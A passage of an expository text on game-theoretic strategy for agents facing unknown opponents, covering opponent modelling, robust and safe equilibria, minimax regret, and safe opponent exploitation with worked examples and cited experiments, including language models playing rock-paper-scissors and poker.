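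Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, found a difficulty in defining such a belief. Decision theorists usually define an agent's probability for an event through bets. The probability is *p* if the agent values a dollar paid when the event happens the same as a dollar paid with a known chance of *p*. In a game, however, offering the bet can change whether the event happens. Suppose two players get 7 each if both choose B, 1 each if both choose A, and 0 if they differ, so B is the natural choice. If each player also holds a side bet that pays 8 when the other chooses A, both choosing A pays 9 each and both choosing B still pays 7 each, while a player who chooses A alone gets 0 and the other gets 8. The bets have turned an easy coordination problem into a stag hunt, in which B is no longer the obvious choice.

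Aumann and Dreze avoid this by having the agent compare only options that leave the game unchanged: playing one of its own strategies, receiving one of the game's outcomes outright, or a lottery over these. They prove that if the agent's preferences meet the standard consistency conditions, and it always prefers a lottery that does better whatever the counterpart does, then it acts as if it assigned probabilities to the counterpart's strategies and maximised expected payoff, though those probabilities may be inaccurate.

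A maximin agent breaks the consistency conditions. In the running example it prefers the mixture (2/5, 3/5) to both rows, whereas an agent that maximises expected payoff never prefers a mixture to the better of the rows it mixes. A best responder therefore has no reason to randomise, which makes it predictable.

### From observations to a prediction

The simplest models are counts of the counterpart's past actions. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has so far. An agent that has seen column 1 in seven rounds out of ten gives it a probability of 0.7 in the next round and plays row 1.

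A Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution over the opponent's possible mixed strategies. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to starting every count above zero. With a starting count of 1 for each column, the same ten rounds give counts of 8 and 4. The agent then predicts column 1 with probability 0.67 and expects a payoff of 1.0 from row 1.

Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that the agent needs only this average prediction, because a strategy has the same expected payoff against a distribution of opponent strategies as against the distribution's mean. This saves a great deal of computation, but it also means that the best response does not depend on how confident the agent is. With starting counts of 1 and 1, the agent plays row 1 before it has seen anything, because its initial prediction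 of 0.5 is above 0.4.

An agent can learn faster if it considers only a few types of opponent. Suppose it assumes the opponent plays column 1 with probability 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1, and considers the three types equally likely. After each round, it multiplies each type's probability by how likely that type was to choose the observed action, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the opponent plays column 1 in seven of ten rounds, the probability of the 0.7 type rises to 86 per cent, that of the 0.4 type falls to 14 per cent, and that of the 0.1 type falls to nearly zero.

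So far the agent has assumed that the opponent isn't modelling it in return. Recursive methods drop this assumption. A level-0 player follows some simple habit, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. Knowing where to stop is hard. In the running example, an agent that expects column 1 plays row 1. An opponent that foresees row 1 plays column 2, an agent that foresees column 2 plays row 2, and an opponent that foresees row 2 plays column 1 again.

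One solution is to estimate the opponent's level as well. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a rock-paper-scissors player keeps a probability for each level, updates it after every move, and responds to the weighted prediction. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a rock-paper-scissors program, written by a language model, that runs many predictors at once. It weights their votes by the fifth power of their scores, so doubling a predictor's score multiplies its weight by 32. The program also estimates which kind of predictor the opponent is using, simulates that predictor's forecast of the program's next move, and counters the opponent's likely reply.

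An agent can also learn to adapt without building an explicit model of its opponent. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, train a neural network that plays a few games against an opponent and then adjusts its parameters to earn more. Training over many opponents tunes the network's starting parameters so that it earns as much as possible after those few games. The procedure also generates its own training opponents. It makes some hard to exploit even after the network has adjusted, and makes others differ from one another so that the network trains against many styles of play.

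### Too little evidence

If the opponent plays column 1 with probability 0.7, the agent has to establish that this is above the break-even point of 0.4. After *n* rounds, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*). The gap of 0.3 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95 per cent threshold, when *n* is about nine. In nine rounds, there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that this opponent plays column 1 three times or fewer, which would wrongly lead the agent to choose row 2.

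Smaller biases take much longer to detect, and exploiting them gains less. At *q* = 0.5, the agent needs about 96 rounds, and row 1 earns 0.3 more than maximin, compared with 0.9 at *q* = 0.7. An agent that acts after nine rounds can also pick the wrong row. An opponent with *q* = 0.3 plays column 1 at least four times in nine rounds about 27 per cent of the time. The agent then chooses row 1 and averages −0.1, 0.3 less than maximin.

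Small errors in the estimate do little harm. Ganzfried and Sun show that if every estimated probability is within *δ* of the true one, a strategy's expected payoff is off by at most *MNδ*, where *M* is the largest payoff in absolute value and *N* is the number of actions. In the running example, an error of 0.05 in *q* changes row 1's expected payoff by 0.15. Larger losses come from wrong assumptions about how the opponent behaves, which more data may not correct.

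Hidden information can make two different opponents look the same. In a poker game Ganzfried and Sun analyse, the opponent holds a king or a jack with equal probability and the agent always holds a queen. The opponent bets $10 or $1, and the agent calls or folds. An opponent that bets $10 only with a king does so half the time, and so does one that bets $10 only with a jack. Calling the $10 bet loses $11 against a king and wins $11 against a jack. If the agent never sees the card, it can't tell these opponents apart however long it plays. Ganzfried and Sun give an exact method for computing the Bayesian prediction in such games, but here the prediction depends on the agent's starting beliefs. In real poker the agent could call to see the card, at the risk of losing $11.

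### A model that leaves out the truth

Suppose the opponent alternates between the two columns. An agent that noticed the pattern would earn 2 and 1 in turn, an average of 1.5 per round. An agent that considers only the three types above becomes increasingly certain that it faces the 0.4 type, because that type best fits the observed frequency of one half. It concludes that its opponent is playing optimally and can't be exploited.

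People often play in patterns like this. In *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, Ganzfried (2023) analysed 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors by each of 500 people. A test of whether they chose the three moves equally often flagged 36 people, when chance alone would flag about 25. A test of whether each choice was independent of the earlier ones flagged 210. An agent that only counted moves would have missed most of these patterns.

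In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) study games in which each action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. One of their opponents always plays a best response to the agent's previous action. An agent that knows this, but not the payoffs, can learn which actions beat which from the opponent's replies. In a game with *n* actions, it wins every round after the first *n* + 1, so in rock-paper-scissors it wins from the fifth round on. But Blum and Dutz also construct a game with six actions in which an agent predicts every move correctly and still never wins, because it relies on a false payoff table that fits everything it has seen.

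### Opponents that change or deceive

An agent that predicts from a count of past actions is slow to detect a change in the opponent's behaviour. Suppose the opponent plays column 1 in 70 of the first 100 rounds and then switches permanently to column 2. If the agent has played row 1 throughout, it is 90 ahead of maximin at the switch. The observed frequency of column 1 stays above 0.4 for another 75 rounds, so the agent keeps playing row 1 and gets −1 each round, 1.2 less than maximin's average. By the time it changes to row 2, it has lost its whole lead. Giving recent rounds more weight would shorten the delay, but the agent would then react more often to patterns that arose by chance.

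A deceptive opponent can set up such a switch without losing anything. Ganzfried describes a method called Deviation-Based Best Response, which plays an equilibrium strategy for an initial period while it observes the opponent, then plays a best response to what it has seen. Against weak poker programs, it earned significantly more than playing the equilibrium strategy throughout. In the running example, however, an agent using this method averages 0.2 during the initial period whatever the opponent does, so the opponent can play column 1 every time at no disadvantage. After 20 such rounds, the agent moves to row 1. The opponent can then play column 2 for 30 rounds before the frequency of column 1 falls to 0.4, and over those rounds the agent earns 36 less than it would with maximin.

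As a safeguard, Ganzfried proposes exploiting only opponents whose play fails a statistical test for equilibrium. This protects the agent from acting on chance patterns, but an opponent can fail the test on purpose by planting a false pattern.

An opponent that knows the counting rule can do more damage. It plays column 2 whenever the count favours row 1, and column 1 whenever the count favours row 2. The agent then gets −1, the worst payoff in the game, in every round, even though column 1 comes up about 40 per cent of the time, as it would with an optimal opponent. Ganzfried and Sun's method lets the agent replace the full best response with one that limits how much it can lose.

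### What modelling has earned in experiments

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models at rock-paper-scissors over 300 rounds. The opponents were 15 simple programs. Seven followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time, such as playing the move that beats the other player's last one. The other eight looked for patterns in their opponent's moves and countered the move they predicted. The human data came from an earlier experiment with 411 participants.

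Against the fixed-rule programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, probably because they found the patterns sooner. No player could exploit the most complex of these programs. Against the two hardest pattern-seeking programs, people and a weaker model, GPT OSS 120B, won less than one round in three, the average for random play, so they would have done better to play maximin. The three stronger models did only slightly better than random play.

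To explain the differences, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predict each player's choices. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The program for people tracks only how often the opponent plays each move. The Gemini programs track how often each move follows the previous one, and the GPT 5.1 program looks two moves back. None of them accounts for the possibility that the opponent is modelling the player, which is consistent with the weak results against the pattern-seeking opponents. The programs predict the choices well, but people and language models may reach those choices in a different way.

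Poker offers a more direct comparison with equilibrium play. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to play Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. In the first phase, the agent played the equilibrium strategy while the network learned to predict its opponents' actions. In the second phase, the network learned to play best responses, with a stronger pull towards equilibrium when the opponent was harder to exploit. During play, the network receives running counts of the opponent's folds, calls and raises in different situations.

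Caen and colleagues tested it on 12 opponents it had not faced in training. The table shows some of the results in big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand. Exploitability is how much a perfect best response would earn above the value of the game.

| Opponent | Exploitability | Gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Raises far too much | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | 0.60 | +0.193 |
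| Calls far too much | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Calls somewhat too much | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Somewhat too passive | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | −0.050 |

StratFormer's average gain over the 12 opponents was 0.106, but most of it came from the one that raised far too much. Without that opponent, the average is 0.041, slightly less than StratFormer lost against equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too often against opponents that rarely fold. They did not test it on opponents that change strategy during a match.

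The StratFormer paper describes its agent as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it lost only 0.050 per hand to the equilibrium strategy. This is weak evidence of safety. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who randomises evenly, but loses every round to one who always chooses paper. A proper test would measure how much a best-responding opponent could win against StratFormer.

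*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) distinguishes playing well from predicting well. In its experiments, language models played 50-round matches of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains 1 for choosing the hider's place and loses 1 otherwise, so either player can secure an average of 0 by tossing a coin. Against a program that models how its opponent learns, the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged −13.5 per match as seeker and −14.4 as hider. After training on examples of good choices, it averaged +2.3 and −1.2 against the same program. But the trained model averaged −14.7 as hider against GPT-5.4, which it had not met in training.

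GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct model of its opponent than at building one. Its estimates of what the opponent expected it to do were less accurate than a constant guess. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true expectations in 54 decisions, it chose the best action 96.3 per cent of the time, up from 66.7 per cent.

An accurate model of its counterpart can also lead an agent to exploit a cooperative partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a language model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In one game against a player that always cooperated, the language model's probability of defecting rose sharply once its reasoning had correctly identified the player as an unconditional cooperator. Defection is the best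 response to such a player. But a counterpart that retaliates behaves identically until someone defects, and trust is difficult to restore afterwards.

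## Assumptions between the worst case and a known opponent

Maximin guards against every strategy the counterpart could play, while a best response relies on a single prediction. Robust game theory covers the ground in between. The agent decides which possibilities to take seriously, finds the worst of them for each of its own strategies, and picks the strategy whose worst result is best. If *T* is the set of counterpart strategies it takes seriously, the agent solves

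max over *s* of ( min over *t* in *T* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ).

The agent's best guarantee is the security level when *T* contains every counterpart strategy, and the payoff of a best response when *T* contains only one. Removing strategies from *T* never lowers the guarantee, but the guarantee then fails if the counterpart uses a strategy outside *T*. Theorists have applied the same idea to uncertain payoffs, to beliefs and to doubts about the counterpart's rationality. Some measure the worst case by how far the agent's payoff falls short of the best it could have achieved.

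### Uncertain payoffs

Players often do not know exactly what an outcome is worth. The standard treatment, which Harsanyi developed, gives them a probability distribution over the possible payoffs. In 2006 Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a model without one. In their robust games, as *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (2016) explains, players know only that the payoff table belongs to some set *U*. If the counterpart plays *t*, the agent solves

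max over *s* of ( min over *A* in *U* of *u*_A(*s*, *t*) ),

where *u*_A is its expected payoff under table *A*. Strategies that solve this problem for every player at once form a robust equilibrium. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that every finite game has one if *U* is bounded.

Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, add a parameter *λ* for the amount of uncertainty, from 0 when payoffs are known to 1 at the maximum. Suppose that in the stag hunt, catching a stag together is worth 4 to each hunter when *λ* is 0 and anything from 2 to 6 when *λ* is 1. Its lowest value is then 4 − 2*λ*. Hunting stag together remains an equilibrium as long as this value is at least 3, the value of a hare, which is true for *λ* up to one half. Above that, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare. When *λ* is one quarter, a hunter should choose stag only if the other is at least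 86 per cent likely to do so, compared with 75 per cent when the payoffs are certain.

A robust equilibrium is also close to an ordinary one when the uncertainty is small. Suppose the worst-case payoff is never more than *d* below the nominal payoff, which ignores the uncertainty. At a robust equilibrium, no player can raise their worst-case payoff by switching strategies, so switching cannot raise their nominal payoff by more than *d*. In *Robust games*, Radi (2017) uses this link to explain why rational players might settle on an approximate equilibrium, and finds significant differences between the robust and nominal versions of a model of two competing firms.

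The weakness of robust games for an agent facing a stranger is that *t* stays fixed in the formula, so the agent is cautious about payoffs but still trusts its counterpart to play an equilibrium. The model even assumes common knowledge that all players handle uncertainty this way. Robust games suit parties who understand each other but are unsure of the payoffs.

### A set of beliefs

An agent that is unsure how its counterpart will behave needs a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Ellsberg, who had criticised the worst-case rule in 1956, gave a famous example in support of such sets in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single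 probability fits these choices, because red and black would each have to be less than 50 per cent likely in urn B, and their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, explain the preference with a set *C* of probability distributions. The person values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If *C* allows for anything from 40 to 60 black balls in urn B, a bet on either colour there is worth a 40 per cent chance of winning, against 50 per cent for urn A. Applied to a game, the value of a strategy is

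*V*(*s*) = min over *π* in *C* of Σₜ *π*(*t*)*u*(*s*, *t*),

where *π*(*t*) is the probability that the counterpart plays *t*.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also identify which preferences lead to this rule. Expected-utility theory requires that a person who prefers one option to another keeps that preference when each is mixed with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state. They add that someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In urn B, for example, choosing the colour by tossing a coin gives an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity, these assumptions hold exactly when the person acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set *C* of distributions. A maximin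 agent violates the conditions behind expected utility but satisfies these weaker ones, with *C* containing every distribution.

In the running example, suppose the agent knows that the opponent plays column 1 with probability *q* between 0.5 and 0.9. Row 1 earns 3*q* − 1, which is at least 0.5. Row 2 earns 1 − 2*q*, which is never above 0, and mixing the rows only lowers the guarantee. So the agent plays row 1 every time and secures 0.5 instead of 0.2. If the agent is wrong about the range and the opponent always plays column 2, the agent gets −1.

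This knowledge is useful only because it excludes the break-even point of 0.4. Both rows earn 0.2 there, so if the set includes 0.4, no strategy can guarantee more than the 0.2 that maximin already guarantees. An agent that believes *q* lies between 0.39 and 0.95 therefore plays the same strategy as one that knows nothing about *q*. If the lower limit rises to 0.41, the agent switches from playing row 1 two-fifths of the time to always playing it, although its guarantee rises only from 0.2 to 0.23.

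### A counterpart that is rational some of the time

An agent may have no range of probabilities in mind but still doubt that its counterpart is rational. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, models the counterpart as rational with probability 1 − *ε* and arbitrary with probability *ε*. To be safe, the agent treats arbitrary play as hostile. The counterpart's overall strategy is

*t* = *εh* + (1 − *ε*)*r*,

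where *h* minimises the agent's payoff against *s* and *r* maximises the counterpart's own. In a safe equilibrium, the agent's strategy *s* is in turn a best response to *t*. The full definition also lets the agent's strategy have a hostile part, in case the counterpart doubts the agent's rationality. Ganzfried notes that a counterpart may look irrational merely because it values the outcomes differently or has computed a different equilibrium.

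In the running example, the agent plays maximin at every value of *ε* because the game is zero-sum. The rational and hostile parts of *t* both minimise the agent's payoff, so all of *t* is a best response to *s* and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The stag hunt is different, because only a hostile partner would leave the agent to hunt stag alone. A rational partner joins in, so an agent that hunts stag averages 4(1 − *ε*). This is at least the 3 it would get from hare when *ε* is no more than one quarter, so hunting stag together remains an equilibrium under moderate doubt about the partner. If a joint stag were worth 100, this would hold for any *ε* up to 97 per cent. Hunting hare is also a safe equilibrium, so the hunters still have to settle on the same one.

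Ganzfried's own illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver goes straight with total probability *z*, swerving earns the agent −*z* and going straight earns 1 − 11*z*, so swerving is better when *z* is above 0.1. A hostile driver always goes straight, so once *ε* exceeds 0.1 the agent should always swerve, which is its maximin strategy. When *ε* is below 0.1, a rational counterpart can go straight just often enough to bring *z* to 0.1. Both actions then earn the agent the same amount, and it swerves 90 per cent of the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. There is also a safe equilibrium in this range in which the agent always goes straight and a rational counterpart swerves. If the rational counterpart instead expects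 the agent to swerve, both go straight and get −10.

In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker picks one to attack. The worst cases in the table follow from the example's payoffs.

| *ε* | Chance of defending targets 1, 2 and 3 | Defender's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
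| Above 0.569 | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium strategy and the last is maximin. In all three safe equilibria, the attacker's overall mixture makes the three defences equally good, and the defender averages −0.96. Maximin guarantees the same −0.96 against any attacker. The first two strategies therefore expose the defender to a much worse outcome and gain nothing even if *ε* is exactly right. Before relying on a safe equilibrium, an agent should compare its expected payoff with the agent's security level.

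Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists. The proof for two players replaces each player with two, one that maximises the original player's payoff and one that minimises the opponent's. The result is an ordinary four-player game, which has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

Computing a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium) for any fixed *ε* below 1. To prove this, Ganzfried adds to an arbitrary game a self-destructive action that gives both players less than any outcome of the original game. Only the hostile parts choose this action, and they always do. The agent's loss from the hostile part is then the same whatever the agent does, so the rational parts must form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. When *ε* = 1 and the agent has no hostile part of its own, the problem reduces to maximin, which a linear program can solve.

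Small games are still manageable. On random two-player games with *ε* = 0.05, Ganzfried's exact method took an average of 0.7 seconds with 20 actions per player and 3.8 seconds with 25. With three players and five actions each, it took almost eight minutes. A faster method based on fictitious play took under 0.03 seconds on two-player games with 25 actions per player. Its average error was 0.04 to 0.05 on payoffs between 0 and 1, and choosing the best of ten starting points cut this to about 0.005.

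An agent with data about its counterpart can replace the hostile part of the mixture with a model of the counterpart's actual errors. The result is similar to the mixture in restricted Nash response, a method for exploiting opponents in zero-sum games.

### Minimising regret

So far the agent has judged each strategy by its lowest payoff. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, instead measures how much the agent loses by not having known the true state of affairs. In a game, the regret of playing *s* against *t* is

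*R*(*s*, *t*) = max over *s*′ of *u*(*s*′, *t*) − *u*(*s*, *t*),

and an agent that follows the minimax regret rule chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Savage called the quantity loss because "regret" seemed too emotional. It differs from learning regret, which compares the agent's earnings over many rounds with those of its best single action.

In the running example, row 1 is the right choice against column 1 and row 2 against column 2, which gives these regrets:

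| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that plays row 1 with probability *p* has regret 3(1 − *p*) against column 1 and 2*p* against column 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 0.6, where both are 1.2. Maximin, with *p* = 0.4, has regret 1.8 against column 1. But at *p* = 0.6 the agent's payoff is 0.8 against column 1 and −0.2 against column 2, so its worst case is 0.4 lower than maximin's. An opponent that knows the agent minimises regret can hold its payoff to −0.2 by playing column 2.

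Savage intended the rule for decisions in which no opponent is trying to hurt the agent, and argued that worst-case payoffs are too pessimistic there. One of the book's examples comes from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A forecaster watches *n* tosses of a coin with an unknown chance *c* of heads, then names a probability *f* for heads on the next toss. The fine is (1 − *f*)² if heads comes up and *f*² if tails does, so the expected fine is

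(*f* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

The fine for naming one half is exactly 1/4 every time. If the coin is fair, any other forecast has a higher expected fine, so a forecaster who minimises the worst expected fine ignores the tosses and always names one half. Regret leaves out the second term, which no forecast can avoid, so only (*f* − *c*)² remains, and the minimax regret rule uses the tosses. After 100 tosses, its expected regret is about 0.002 whatever the coin's bias, while naming one half has a regret of 0.16 if *c* is 0.9.

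Like maximin, minimax regret requires an agent to know only its own payoffs, but it also considers missed opportunities. In the stag hunt, choosing hare when the other hunter chooses stag has a regret of 1, and choosing stag alone has a regret of 3. The agent balances these regrets by hunting stag a quarter of the time. If catching a stag together were worth 100 to each hunter, the first regret would be 97 and the agent would hunt stag 97 per cent of the time. Two such hunters would average about 94 each, compared with 3 for two maximin hunters. In the original game, however, two hunters who minimise regret average 2.5 each, less than the 3 either could secure by choosing hare.

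Finding a minimax-regret strategy is no harder than finding a maximin strategy. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) treats the problem as a zero-sum game between the decision maker and an imaginary opponent who picks the scenario with the most regret. A linear program solves this game if the regret table is small enough to write out.

An agent can also limit the scenarios it considers. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, by Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), studies players who know each other's possible types but not how likely each type is. Each player minimises its largest regret over those types, given the strategy that each type plays. Hyafil and Boutilier prove that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game if players can use mixed strategies. They warn that computing minimax regret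 directly is often infeasible when there are many possible decisions and payoffs.

Suppose the opponent in the running example plays column 1 with probability *q*, which is 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1. The agent's regret is 1.5(1 − *p*) against the first type, 0 against the second and 1.5*p* against the third. To minimise its largest regret, the agent plays each row half the time, which limits that regret to 0.75. Maximising the lowest expected payoff over the same three types still selects the maximin strategy, because the 0.4 type is among them. If *q* is instead known to lie between 0.5 and 0.9, both rules select row 1, which is the best choice throughout that range.

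The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a flaw in minimax regret. Adding an option that the agent never uses can change its choice among the others. If the running example had a third row that paid −10 against column 1 and 3 against column 2, row 2 would no longer be the best reply to column 2, and the regrets against that column would rise to 4 for row 1 and 2 for row 2. The agent would still never play the new row, but it would play row 1 only 20 per cent of the time instead of 60. The maximin strategy would stay the same. Savage compares this behaviour to that of a shopper who asks for duck instead of chicken on hearing that the butcher also has goose. He defends minimax regret only as a rule of thumb for when nobody can say which option is best.

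*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) describes how Ludovic Renou and Karl Schlag combine regret with partial trust. Players assume that opponents follow the equilibrium with probability 1 − *ε* and assume nothing about their behavior otherwise. The resulting equilibria can include strategies that common knowledge of rationality would rule out. Researchers also use minimax regret as a training objective for agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates.

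### Who chooses the set

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the set of payoffs or beliefs, or the value of *ε*, and that choice can determine the agent's strategy. In the running example, moving one end of a range from 0.39 to 0.41 changes the strategy completely. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not help a designer choose the set of beliefs, because it derives the set from preferences the agent already has, and the designer has to supply those preferences.

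The agent can estimate the set from data if the counterpart's habits are stable. The next table assumes the agent has seen the counterpart play column 1 in about 70 per cent of rounds. The intervals in the table are ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are only approximate for so few rounds.

| Column 1 seen | Range for *q* | Strategy | Guarantee within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 rounds | 0.29 to 1 | Maximin | 0.2 |
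| 14 of 20 rounds | 0.50 to 0.90 | Row 1 | 0.5 |
| 70 of 100 rounds | 0.61 to 0.79 | Row 1 | 0.83 |

An agent that best-responds to the average prediction would play row 1 in all three cases, however little it had seen. The agent here waits to do so until its interval excludes the break-even point. About one interval in twenty will still miss the true probability, and no interval protects against an opponent that deliberately plays a misleading pattern.

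Where data are lacking, knowledge of the field can narrow the set. Savage describes an investigator who allows for every opinion that specialists would consider reasonable and leaves out those they would call absurd. Ganzfried suggests a larger *ε* in areas such as driving and national security, where misjudging an irrational opponent can lead to deaths. Two careful designers may make these judgements differently. Maximin also requires judgement, because somebody has to list the counterpart's possible actions. In Ismail's example, adding one self-destructive action to that list reduces a guarantee of 3 to 0.

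A designer may find it easier to say how much loss the agent can tolerate than to say what its counterpart might do. Zhang and Morsky (2024), in *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control*, start from the lowest expected payoff a player is willing to accept, which may be below its security level, and use linear constraints to describe all the strategies that meet this limit. In the running example, an agent that can accept an average payoff of −0.2 may play row 1 between 27 and 60 per cent of the time. It can use its model of the opponent to choose within that range, and a mistake in the model cannot push its average payoff below −0.2.

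## Exploiting an opponent within a fixed loss limit

An agent that accepts an average payoff of −0.2 in the running example puts 0.4 at risk, because it could have secured 0.2. McCracken and Bowling (2004) define this kind of limit in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, calling a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is at most ε below the security level whatever the opponent does. The set of such strategies is SAFE(ε), and SAFE(0) contains only the maximin strategies. Here ε is an amount of payoff, whereas in a safe equilibrium it was the probability of irrational play. The agent plays the strategy in SAFE(ε) that earns the most against its model of the opponent.

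### What a unit of risk buys

Suppose the agent models the opponent as playing column 1 with probability 0.7. If the agent plays row 1 with a probability *p* above the maximin strategy's 0.4, its average payoff is 1.5*p* − 0.4 when the model is right. Its worst case is an opponent that always plays column 2, against which it averages 1 − 2*p*. Raising *p* by 0.05 therefore adds 0.075 to the average payoff when the model is right and takes 0.1 from the worst-case average.

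| Loss limit ε | Share of row 1 | Payoff if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 1.1 | −1 |

This trade is worth making only if the model is likely enough to be right. If it is right with probability *w*, and the opponent otherwise always plays column 2, leaving maximin raises the average payoff only when 0.075*w* is more than 0.1(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The threshold is the same for every loss limit because gain and risk grow in proportion. An agent that knew *w* would therefore play either maximin or row 1 every time. A limit in between suits an agent that cannot estimate *w*, or one whose owner cannot tolerate the worst case.

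The threshold for *w* is lower if the opponent is less hostile when the model is wrong. If the opponent then plays column 1 with probability 0.3, the agent loses only 0.025 by raising *p* by 0.05, and *w* only needs to exceed 1/4. If the opponent instead plays optimally, the agent loses nothing by leaving maximin.

### Keeping an account of losses

With a fixed ε, an opponent that sees through the agent can take ε from it in every round. McCracken and Bowling therefore adjust the limit to the agent's results. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, sets the limit for the next round to

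ε(*t* + 1) = ε(*t*) + *f*(*t* + 1) + *V*(*t*) − *v*,

where *v* is the security level and *V*(*t*) is the average payoff of the agent's mixed strategy against the action that the opponent chose in round *t*. The term *f*(*t*) is an allowance that shrinks over time. McCracken and Bowling use β/*t*, where β is the difference between the security level and the lowest payoff in the game.

Earning more than *v* raises the limit, and earning less lowers it. The agent never risks more than the current limit, so its total shortfall can't exceed the sum of the allowances. In the running example β is 1.2, and the allowances for 1,000 rounds add up to about 9. Even against the worst opponent, the agent therefore averages at most 0.009 per round below its security level, and this figure approaches zero as the match gets longer.

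McCracken and Bowling tested Safe Policy Selection on 24 rock-paper-scissors programs from a programming competition. Each program first played 1,000 rounds against every other program and against a maximin player, which came 20th out of 25. Each program in turn then recommended moves to Safe Policy Selection, which followed them as far as its loss limit allowed. Fifteen programs scored significantly more this way, and none scored significantly less. The score of the weakest program, Peterbot, rose from −19,674 to 101, while that of the winner, Iocaine Powder, hardly changed. RussRocker4, a mid-table program, lost to Iocaine Powder by an average of 14 points instead of 519, and still beat Peterbot by 992.

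McCracken and Bowling compare the algorithm to insurance because it prevents large losses but cannot turn a poor model into a good one. In a few matches, programs did worse with the algorithm than without it. The program Knucklehead beat Peterbot by 803 on its own but by only 279 with the algorithm, possibly because small changes in one program's play can trigger a different style in the other.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

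Safe Policy Selection can finish a match slightly below the security level because of its allowances. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without this shortfall. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). The agent starts with nothing to risk and gets no allowance. It plays an equilibrium strategy until the opponent makes a mistake that raises the agent's expected payoff above the value of the game. The agent can risk this excess, called a gift, in later rounds, and its expected total for the match never falls below what maximin guarantees.

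Many mistakes are not gifts, because an opponent's strategy is a gift only if it is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent. In the running example, the maximin agent still earns only 0.2 against an opponent that always plays column 1. The account stays empty, so the agent has to play maximin for the whole match. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts either.

If the game also has a third column that pays the agent 1 in either row, an opponent that plays it once gives the agent 0.8 more than the security level. In the next round, the agent can play row 1 with 80 per cent probability. Its expected payoff for that round is then 0.8 if the 0.7 model is right and −0.6 in the worst case. Even in the worst case, its expected total over the two rounds is 0.4, the same total that maximin guarantees.

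The account must record expected payoffs, not actual winnings. Suppose the opponent in the original game plays column 1 and then column 2. A maximin agent wins 2 in the first round with probability 0.4 and loses 1 otherwise. If it wins, treats the win as a gift and plays row 1 next, it loses 1 in the second round. If it loses the first round, it plays maximin again and averages 0.2. Its expected total is −0.08, compared with 0.4 for playing maximin in both rounds, because it risked winnings that came from luck.

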